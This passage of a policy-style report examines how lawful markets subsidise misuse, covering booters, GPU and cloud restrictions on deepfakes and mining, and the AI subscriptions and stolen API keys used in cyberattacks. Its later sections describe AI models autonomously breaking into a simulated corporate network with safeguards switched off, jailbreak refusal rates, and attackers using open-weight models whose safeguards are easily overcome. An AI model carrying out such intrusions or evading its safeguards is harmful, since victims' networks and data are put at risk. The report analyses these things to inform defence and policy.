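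Booters now mainly use cryptocurrency, so they no longer depend on a payment company. The market also grew without PayPal, so booters evidently remained profitable. In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, attacks were roughly flat until the start of 2017 and then rose steadily for two years.

Some of the inconvenience to customers remains. A teenager who wants to knock an opponent offline still has to obtain cryptocurrency first, and at vDOS that was enough to lose most PayPal customers. The 11 percent figure dates from 2015 and 2016, however, and buying cryptocurrency has become easier since then. Many customers still buy it with a card or bank transfer from a regulated exchange, but the exchange can see only that they are buying cryptocurrency, whereas PayPal could connect an account directly to a booter.

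## Graphics cards and free cloud processors: limits on computing

Payment companies can't stop someone from making sexual fakes at home with free software, because there is no payment to block. But that person still needs a powerful processor, usually a graphics card designed for video games, or access to someone else's. Companies and governments have tried to restrict both. Google banned deepfakes from its free cloud processors, the chip company Nvidia limited how fast its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and the United States restricted exports of the fastest gaming cards to China. Only Google's ban targeted a misuse covered in this report, but the other two show how well limits on consumer hardware work.

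### Why chips for games suit AI

A video game has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Most pixels don't depend on their neighbours, so a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones quickly. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and that work also splits into thousands of small, independent calculations.

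According to *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026), researchers could use GPUs for non-graphics work from around 2001, but at first they had to write their calculations as graphics operations. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let researchers program the chips directly. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, on two gaming cards and won a leading competition by a wide margin. GPUs then became the standard equipment for AI.

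Gamers paid for Nvidia's chips, but mostly not for CUDA. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2026 *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Nvidia's chief executive recalls that CUDA raised the cost of each gaming card by 50 percent and that gamers would not pay extra for it. Nvidia's gross margin was 35 percent, so a card that sold for $100 had cost $65 to make and now cost about $97.50. Shareholders bore most of that loss in the hope of selling to scientists later, much as investors paid for ElevenLabs before it had many customers. Gamers helped by already buying millions of cards a year. Many researchers played games or built their own computers, so they already owned a chip that could run CUDA.

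### Who subsidises whom now

Nvidia's accounts show how far the balance has shifted since then.

| Period | Gaming | Data centres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | $16 billion | $193.7 billion | $215.9 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | Part of $8.2 billion | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion |

Gaming fell from 56 percent of Nvidia's revenue to about 7 percent in ten years. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center revenue* gives the split for the year to January 2026, and Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026) gives the figures for the latest quarter. Since the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia has combined gaming with cars, workstations and other products instead of reporting it separately, according to Our World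 in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026).

Data centres now bring in most of the money that Nvidia can spend on chip design, and some of the resulting improvements reach gaming cards. Anyone who generates images on a gaming card benefits from AI companies' spending, whatever the images show. But the cards have not become cheaper. In mid-2026 Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 5090, was selling for over $4,000, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI*, although it had earlier been available for under $2,500. AI companies compete with gamers for memory and manufacturing capacity, which probably explains part of the increase.

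### Google's ban on deepfakes

Google Colab lets people run programs on Google's computers through a web browser, and its basic version is free. Google runs it mainly for students, teachers and AI researchers, but until 2022 people also used it to train face-swapping models.

Early face-swapping programs needed days of training for each pair of faces, and a detailed swap could need more memory than an ordinary graphics card had. Cloud processors offered up to 80 gigabytes, according to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*, though free users got whatever capacity was left over. If a similar processor rented for 50 cents an hour, using a free one for three days of training would have saved $36, or about two-fifths of the average asking price for a custom video on MrDeepFakes. But Google ends free sessions after 12 hours at most, so users had to start at least six sessions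 to complete three days of training.

In 2022 Google added "creating deepfakes" to the activities it bans on Colab, which also include cryptocurrency mining, password cracking and denial-of-service attacks. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google declines to explain how it detects violations because "bad actors try to take advantage of the compute subsidies Colab offers". These subsidies are much like a consumer subsidy for running costs.

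People who ran DeepFaceLab, the most popular face-swapping program, got a warning that Google might restrict their use of Colab. At the time, FaceSwap, a less popular program, triggered no warning. Google may therefore have been looking for a particular program rather than for face swapping in general. Detecting a particular program is simpler, but Google would have to update its detection whenever people switched programs.

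Matt Tora, one of FaceSwap's developers, doubted that Google had banned deepfakes from Colab for ethical reasons, according to The Decoder. Tora thought Google wanted to keep Colab's processors available for AI researchers, and called that understandable. Google's later rules suggest that this was not the only reason. Google restricts training chess programs and running image generators through a separate web page on the free version of Colab because they use so much computing, but it lets paying customers do both. If computing load were its only objection to deepfakes, Google could have let people pay for those too, but it bans them for free and paying users alike on every processor that Colab manages.

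Nobody seems to have tracked where users went after the ban. The Decoder expected it to do little to stop the spread of deepfakes, since many other companies rented out powerful processors fairly cheaply. Han and colleagues found that some members of the MrDeepFakes forum rented processors. Others may have moved to the newer one-photo programs, which made free processors much less important.

The ban probably raised the computing cost of a trained face swap from nothing to perhaps a few tens of dollars. That would discourage a teenager with no money more than someone who sold videos. The ban also affected people who swapped faces for harmless reasons, such as amateur film-makers, because Google banned the technique whether or not the people shown had agreed.

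### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running a calculation on computers a huge number of times. Gaming cards were good at mining Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, and in 2021 miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. Mining was legal in most countries, but Nvidia said it wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers".

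In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, its first card with a built-in limiter, which cut Ethereum mining to about half the card's normal speed. A miner would have needed about two of these cards to earn what one could have earned without the limiter. Nvidia extended a revised limiter to most of its other gaming cards that summer.

The limiter lost its effect in stages. Nvidia once mistakenly published software that removed it, then quickly withdrew the software. Outside programmers restored mining to about 70 percent of full speed within months of the revised version's release. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that defeating the limiter completely took about a year. This happened in early May 2022, some 15 months after the first limited card went on sale. A third version, which Nvidia put in two cards released that year, lasted only a few months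 before the mining company NiceHash restored 90 percent of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Like developing a product, defeating a lock takes difficult work only once. After one group has done it, everyone else can copy the result with almost no effort. NiceHash had a good reason to do that work because its business depended on miners. While individual miners waited, they risked installing malware that criminals had disguised as programs for removing the limiter.

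Nvidia may still have got much of what it wanted. By the time the limiter failed, cryptocurrency prices were falling, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the supply and pricing of graphics cards seemed better than ever. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. A lock that lasts about a year can be worthwhile if the demand it is meant to block doesn't last much longer. But neither outlet measured whether the limiter had lowered prices for gamers, and the fall in cryptocurrency prices would have lowered them anyway.

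Demand for sexual fakes has lasted much longer than the Ethereum boom, and a limiter against them would be harder to design. Ethereum mining repeated one distinctive calculation, which the card could detect. Generating a fake nude uses the same kinds of multiplication as removing a stranger from a holiday photo, so a limiter couldn't use the arithmetic to determine whether the person in the picture consented. Nvidia could slow down all AI work on gaming cards, but lawful users would lose as much speed as misusers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has done something similar for China with the RTX 5090D, a version of its best gaming card that limits AI work and mining and prevents buyers from combining several cards.

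### Export controls on gaming cards

The RTX 5090D exists because of American export rules. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China to slow the country's AI development, especially for military use. In October 2023 it extended the rules to the fastest gaming cards.

Under the US export rule, a chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The rule exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not designed or marketed for data centres. This consumer exemption covers nearly all gaming cards, but not the RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, which scored about 5,300. Exporters of such cards could notify the US government in advance instead of applying for a full licence, but Nvidia chose to make a slightly slower version for China.

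The restricted chips still reached China. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes meeting middlemen who connected buyers with suppliers, and repair shops that salvaged parts from broken GPUs. Because the trade broke American law rather than Chinese law, people in China could do it fairly openly.

*China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that by June 2026 restricted Nvidia hardware was selling in China for about twice its original price, and for as much as $1.1 million. This is the clearest price increase after any of the three limits, although strong demand for AI chips probably contributed. The highest prices are for equipment far more powerful than a gaming card, so the price increase for gaming cards alone may be different.

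Enforcement became stricter in 2026. Nvidia reportedly removed many companies from its list of authorised customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that others were genuine businesses (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). US officials nevertheless found gaps in the company's checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). In October, American prosecutors accused the head of a California technology company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China. Prosecutors also named the RTX 4090 and 5090 in the case (Connor, 2026, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*).

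The controls also affect ordinary shoppers. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) describes an American retailer that requires buyers of the card to show identification and declare that they will not export it. Federal law does not appear to require this. The check makes small-scale smugglers easier to trace, but it would do little about fakes or fraud, because buyers who intend to misuse a card at home can truthfully sign the declaration.

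A higher price would not deter them much either. At ten seconds per image, a card running continuously can produce more than three million images a year. If a similar control doubled the price of a $4,000 card for someone running an undressing site, the extra $4,000 would add about an eighth of a cent to the cost of each image over that year. In July 2024 these sites charged an average of 31 cents per image.

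### The access effect and the performance effect

Even a limit that works may lose its force as computing becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how the cost of training a model falls. The paper's argument comes down to one formula:

performance = A(H(investment))

H is the number of computing operations a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. A is how much performance those operations yield, and it rises as researchers find more efficient methods. The access effect is that the same performance requires a smaller investment, and the performance effect is that the same investment yields better performance.

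By the paper's figures, the computing that a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computing needed to train a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, better chips would cut the cost of training such a model by a factor of four and better methods by a factor of about 40, or roughly 160 combined. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017, so it should have cost a little over $6 in 2021, and it actually cost $5.

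The performance effect can help defenders, because the companies that reach a dangerous capability first can use their better models to prepare for its spread. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up the "critical period" and suggest that governments may sometimes want to extend it by limiting irresponsible groups' access to computing.

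The advantage of greater computing power shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest company can no longer do much better than a student. Many consumer misuses probably have a low ceiling too. A cloned voice only has to convince a worried parent on a bad phone line, so misusers with cheap voice models will still be able to deceive people, even though large companies may build better ones.

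The basic model makes two false assumptions, that everyone trains their own models and that everyone spends the same amount each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. But when a company releases an open-weight model, misusers need only enough computing to run or adapt it.

### What a gaming card can run

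The research group Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a single RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that then cost less than $2,500, could run language models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on an index of several tests, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, a leading model in December 2024.

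Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Its data end in August 2025. By mid-2026 the same card cost at least 60 percent more than the estimate assumed, so matching an older frontier model at home has become more expensive in that respect, even though small models have kept improving.

The estimate also covers only running a finished model. Training one is far more expensive. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. At $4,000 each, $100 million would buy 25,000 gaming cards.

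### Which misuses a limit could reach

The misuses in the earlier cases need very different amounts of computing.

| Task | Training for each new person | What the misuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning a voice | None | A hosted service or a suitable home computer |
| Swapping a face from one photo | None | A gaming computer |
| Adding a person to an image model | About 15 minutes | A card with 24 gigabytes of memory |
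| Swapping a face with an early program | Up to several days | A powerful card, owned or rented |
| Training a frontier language model | Does not apply | Millions of dollars' worth of computing |

A compute limit is unlikely to stop the first three. People already own millions of suitable cards, and any limit strict enough to prevent such small jobs would also prevent most gaming and photo editing. Limiting new cards would leave the old ones in use. This would hinder misusers somewhat when newer models needed more memory, but hobbyists often find ways to run popular models on cheaper hardware.

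Large undressing sites may need few processors even though they serve many people, so limits on computing may be less effective against them than their size suggests. The ten leading sites received about 38 million visits in October 2026, an average of 3.8 million each. If every visit produced one image and each image took ten seconds, 15 cards running day and night could handle an average site's traffic. Busy hours and video would require several times as many, but still far fewer than a large lawful business rents. A cloud company could close such a site's account if it knew what the site was doing, but it could not tell from the amount of computing alone.

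Limits on computing could restrict the early face-swapping programs because they needed days of computing for each new face, and many of their users depended on free processors. Google could withdraw those processors without affecting anyone who owned a graphics card. Withdrawing free computing could also work against other misuses that rely on it, though it raises their cost only to the market price of computing.

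Limits on computing are most likely to work on the training of frontier models, which few organisations can afford and which takes thousands of specialised chips. Such a limit could delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability, such as finding new ways to break into computers, but it would not affect a capable model that somebody had already released. To use a newer model than their own graphics card can run, people must rent access from the company that operates it. Prices for this access have been falling quickly, but the company can decide whom to serve and which requests to refuse.

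## AI subscriptions and cyberattacks

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to general-purpose AI models, which can be used to plan a holiday, write software or break into a computer network. Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription, while businesses that build a model into their own products pay by the amount of text it processes and produces. Hackers pay the same prices, or nothing if they use someone else's account. It is hard to say how much of the models' cost lawful customers have covered, because investors have also put in a lot of money.

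### Who pays for the models

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published that September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Many people use free versions, which cost the company money to run, so this figure doesn't show how much consumers pay. If one user in twenty paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $14.4 billion a year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

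Nobody seems to have published a current breakdown of how subscribers, businesses and investors share these costs, so the size of the consumer subsidy isn't reliably known. Businesses are lawful customers too, and they may matter more here than their share of customers would imply. Many of them pay for models that are good at programming, and a model that can find mistakes in a company's own software can also find them in other people's. People who only use a chatbot for things like recipes help pay for that ability too, though they don't need it.

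Two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote in their April *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. No criminal group could have paid to train a frontier model, so this misuse would almost certainly have cost more without the lawful market and its investors.

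### How fast the price falls

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of getting a given test score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

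The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. An attacker willing to wait a year after a capability first appears therefore avoids most of the cost.

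Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another. None of the five tests behind the 13-fold figure measures hacking. One reader of the estimate commented that a real job also requires retries, checks and human approval, so its cost should fall more slowly. Attackers can skip the approval, but they still pay for failed attempts.

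Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because companies sell below cost. If so, investors are paying some of the running costs of attacks as well as the cost of developing the models. That part of the saving would disappear if the companies had to make a profit.

### A simulated break-in for $168

A complete break-in now has a known price, at least in a simulation. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber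 range* (Zorz, 2026).

The network had separate corporate, management and research sections. Its internal traffic was protected, and its computers ran software to detect attacks. Nobody had planted a way in. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

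Eight months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a much easier AISI test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the early results.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
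| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60 percent less than the $429 for GPT-6 Astra's median run, which took 42.6 hours. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A security specialist who charged $100 an hour would cost more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in less than two hours.

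The $168 in the cost formula is the cost of computing. The labour cost was close to zero because nobody helped the model during a run. The success rate was 100 percent, but 12 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of only 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5 percent of the time. With a 78 percent success rate, each successful break-in would cost about $215, which is hardly more of an obstacle.

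Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the price doesn't include any work needed to get around them on a public model. No security staff were watching the network, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

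Other differences from a real company could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. The network was small and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But it also had no real employees or forgotten old equipment, which often give attackers a way in. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might improve the models' results.

A separate evaluation suggests that the improvement extends beyond this one network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks involving real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy tasks, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category. If an attempt costs the same with both models, the improvement on hard tasks cuts the average cost of each success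 by more than half.

### What attackers were using in autumn 2026

Attackers don't necessarily need the best models. On November 24, 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that they saw attackers using software written for authorised security testing, which lets an AI model work through an attack largely by itself. The attackers connected this software to cheap open-weight models or to frontier models they accessed through illegal resellers. The effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of victims' systems.

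The attackers therefore benefited from at least two lawful markets. Developers of open-weight models paid to develop the models and gave them away, and security testers created demand for the software that directs them. One such testing tool was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

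None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The NCSC officials wrote that organisations could have fixed most of them earlier, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were faster, more thorough and cheaper than before. They were easy to detect because the tools generate so much activity, although future versions may generate less.

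Old models are good enough partly because they can exploit old weaknesses. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI, and that many do well with older open-weight models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave a model only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Finding flaws left unfixed for years seems to be another task with a low performance ceiling.

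Open-weight models have also stayed close to the frontier. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The model was competitive on structured security tasks with leading American models from November and December 2025, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Smaller open-weight models can run on a gaming graphics card at home, where no company can ban the user.

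There is less evidence on the number of attacks than on their cost. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's warning came two months later. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives a count, so it is unclear how many AI-assisted attacks were additional and how many replaced attacks people would have carried out by hand. In December, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reported that some firms lacked the capacity to handle the increase and blamed AI, but other firms disagreed.

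### Stolen access and unpaid bills

An attacker can also use a frontier model without paying for it. Businesses connect their software to a model with an access key, a long password that the AI company uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone who steals the key can use the model until the owner or the company notices.

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* (2026) describes a Russian speaker who used Google's Gemini to run a fraud operation aimed at Americans. He kept its cost near zero by rotating through 73 API keys that were probably stolen. In the cost formula, the computing cost shifts to the keys' owners. This is technically a consumer subsidy, but the customers who pay it never agreed to it and may not know about it.

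The man had run a Telegram channel for five years, posing as an American patriot, and began automating it with AI in September 2025. Trend Micro estimates that the work had previously required a team of writers, social media managers, IT staff and programmers. The automated channel still took some of his time. After one 16-hour session he apparently slept, then found that his program had posted every 20 minutes through the night and had used Russian slang in messages supposedly written by an American veteran.

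The results were modest. The channel had about 17,000 subscribers. He obtained the passwords of 29 website administrators, got into at least one company and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. A planned sale of digital tokens was disrupted before it earned much money. He had nearly free computing but no reliable way to turn access into income, which suggests collecting money was a bigger obstacle for him than paying for AI.

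This is one case, and he was discovered because he accidentally exposed his files. More careful criminals may earn more. The security company Rapid7 describes a wider market in stolen AI accounts and keys, but calls it volatile and full of hype. Some sellers offer useful services, while others repackage public models at inflated prices or disappear soon after opening. A novice who buys from the wrong seller could therefore pay more than an ordinary subscriber.

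### Bans, identity checks and delayed releases

AI companies and governments have several ways to make hacking with AI models more expensive, but nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these methods has raised the price attackers pay or reduced the number of attacks. Most of the available evidence is about how a model responds to a request.

Account bans force an attacker to find another account. That is a real obstacle for someone who used their own name and bank card, but a person with 73 stolen keys loses little more than 1 percent of them with each ban. Counts of misuse at a single company are also hard to interpret. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed a year of Anthropic's reports on misuse, notes that Anthropic can see only what happens on its own models. Use for scam emails fell by 8.6 percent in those reports. The law firm suspects that attackers had moved on to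 more significant uses, but they could also have switched to another company's model or an open-weight one.

Identity checks would raise the expected penalty as well as the cost of replacing a banned account. The best guide to their effect is the jump in the price of fake Google accounts after Google began requiring phone verification. Researchers could find out whether checks work for AI accounts by tracking prices over time from the same kinds of sellers. But checks don't prevent the use of a stolen key, because its lawful owner has already passed them.

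Under vetted access, a company lets approved security professionals use hacking-related features that it denies other customers. This protects useful work better than refusing everyone, though students and small firms may struggle to get approval. A vetted account would also be more valuable to steal. There is no public evidence on whether vetting has changed attackers' costs.

OpenAI says it also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts it considers higher risk. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker would need about 12 attempts on average, instead of between two and three, if each attempt had an independent chance of success. Attempts are not independent, though, because others can copy a trick that works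 until the company blocks it, as they could with Nvidia's mining limiter. The extra work may therefore fall mainly on whoever finds the trick.

Action against resellers would be worth trying because an AI company can investigate them as researchers once investigated spam sellers and booters. The company could buy access from a reseller, send a distinctive request and see which of its accounts the request came through. Closing that account would cut off all the reseller's customers who shared it. Key owners can help by limiting spending on each key. But resellers can replace closed accounts, so the work would have to continue. No published prices show what effect it has had, and a higher price in such an unreliable market might reflect hype rather than scarcity.

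OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented, if any. The restriction could not have held back capable models for long, since later that year GPT-6 Astra solved a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never could.

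A delay gives defenders a longer head start, which helps most when the new model can do something no available model can. A delay would have made little difference to the attacks of autumn 2026 that relied on cheap open-weight models and familiar weaknesses.

### Defenders can use the same models

The falling price of AI also helps network defenders. In June 2026, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that frontier models were finding flaws for the British government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). Defenders have an advantage in this search because they can give a model their own code and records, which outsiders often cannot see.

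Checking the results takes more work. One UK government team ran its public code through six AI stages, each reviewing and challenging the one before. In one case the system lowered a finding's severity after establishing that a backup mechanism existed. A team member still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Finding a possible flaw may soon cost almost nothing, but a person has to decide whether it is real, write or approve a fix, and make sure the fix doesn't break anything.

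Those repairs can themselves cause damage. Johnson reports that American policymakers were concerned in November about outages that seemed to result partly from widespread patching of flaws AI had found. A hospital may have to stop treating patients if an update fails, whereas an attacker whose program fails can try another target.

Attackers may benefit more from AI at first. David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, is more hopeful about the longer term. He compares the coming years to a forest fire that causes widespread damage but also clears the brush that made it so dangerous. Organisations that survive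 would have fewer old weaknesses, but only if they pay for the repairs. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

Unlike bans and refusals, repairs work whatever model the attacker uses and whoever paid for it. Suppose an attempt costs $168 and succeeds against one organisation in ten. Each success then costs $1,680, and an attacker can make money from fairly small victims. If basic maintenance cut the success rate to one in a hundred, each success would cost $16,800. An AI company would have to raise its prices tenfold to have the same effect, and the increase wouldn't affect attackers using stolen keys.
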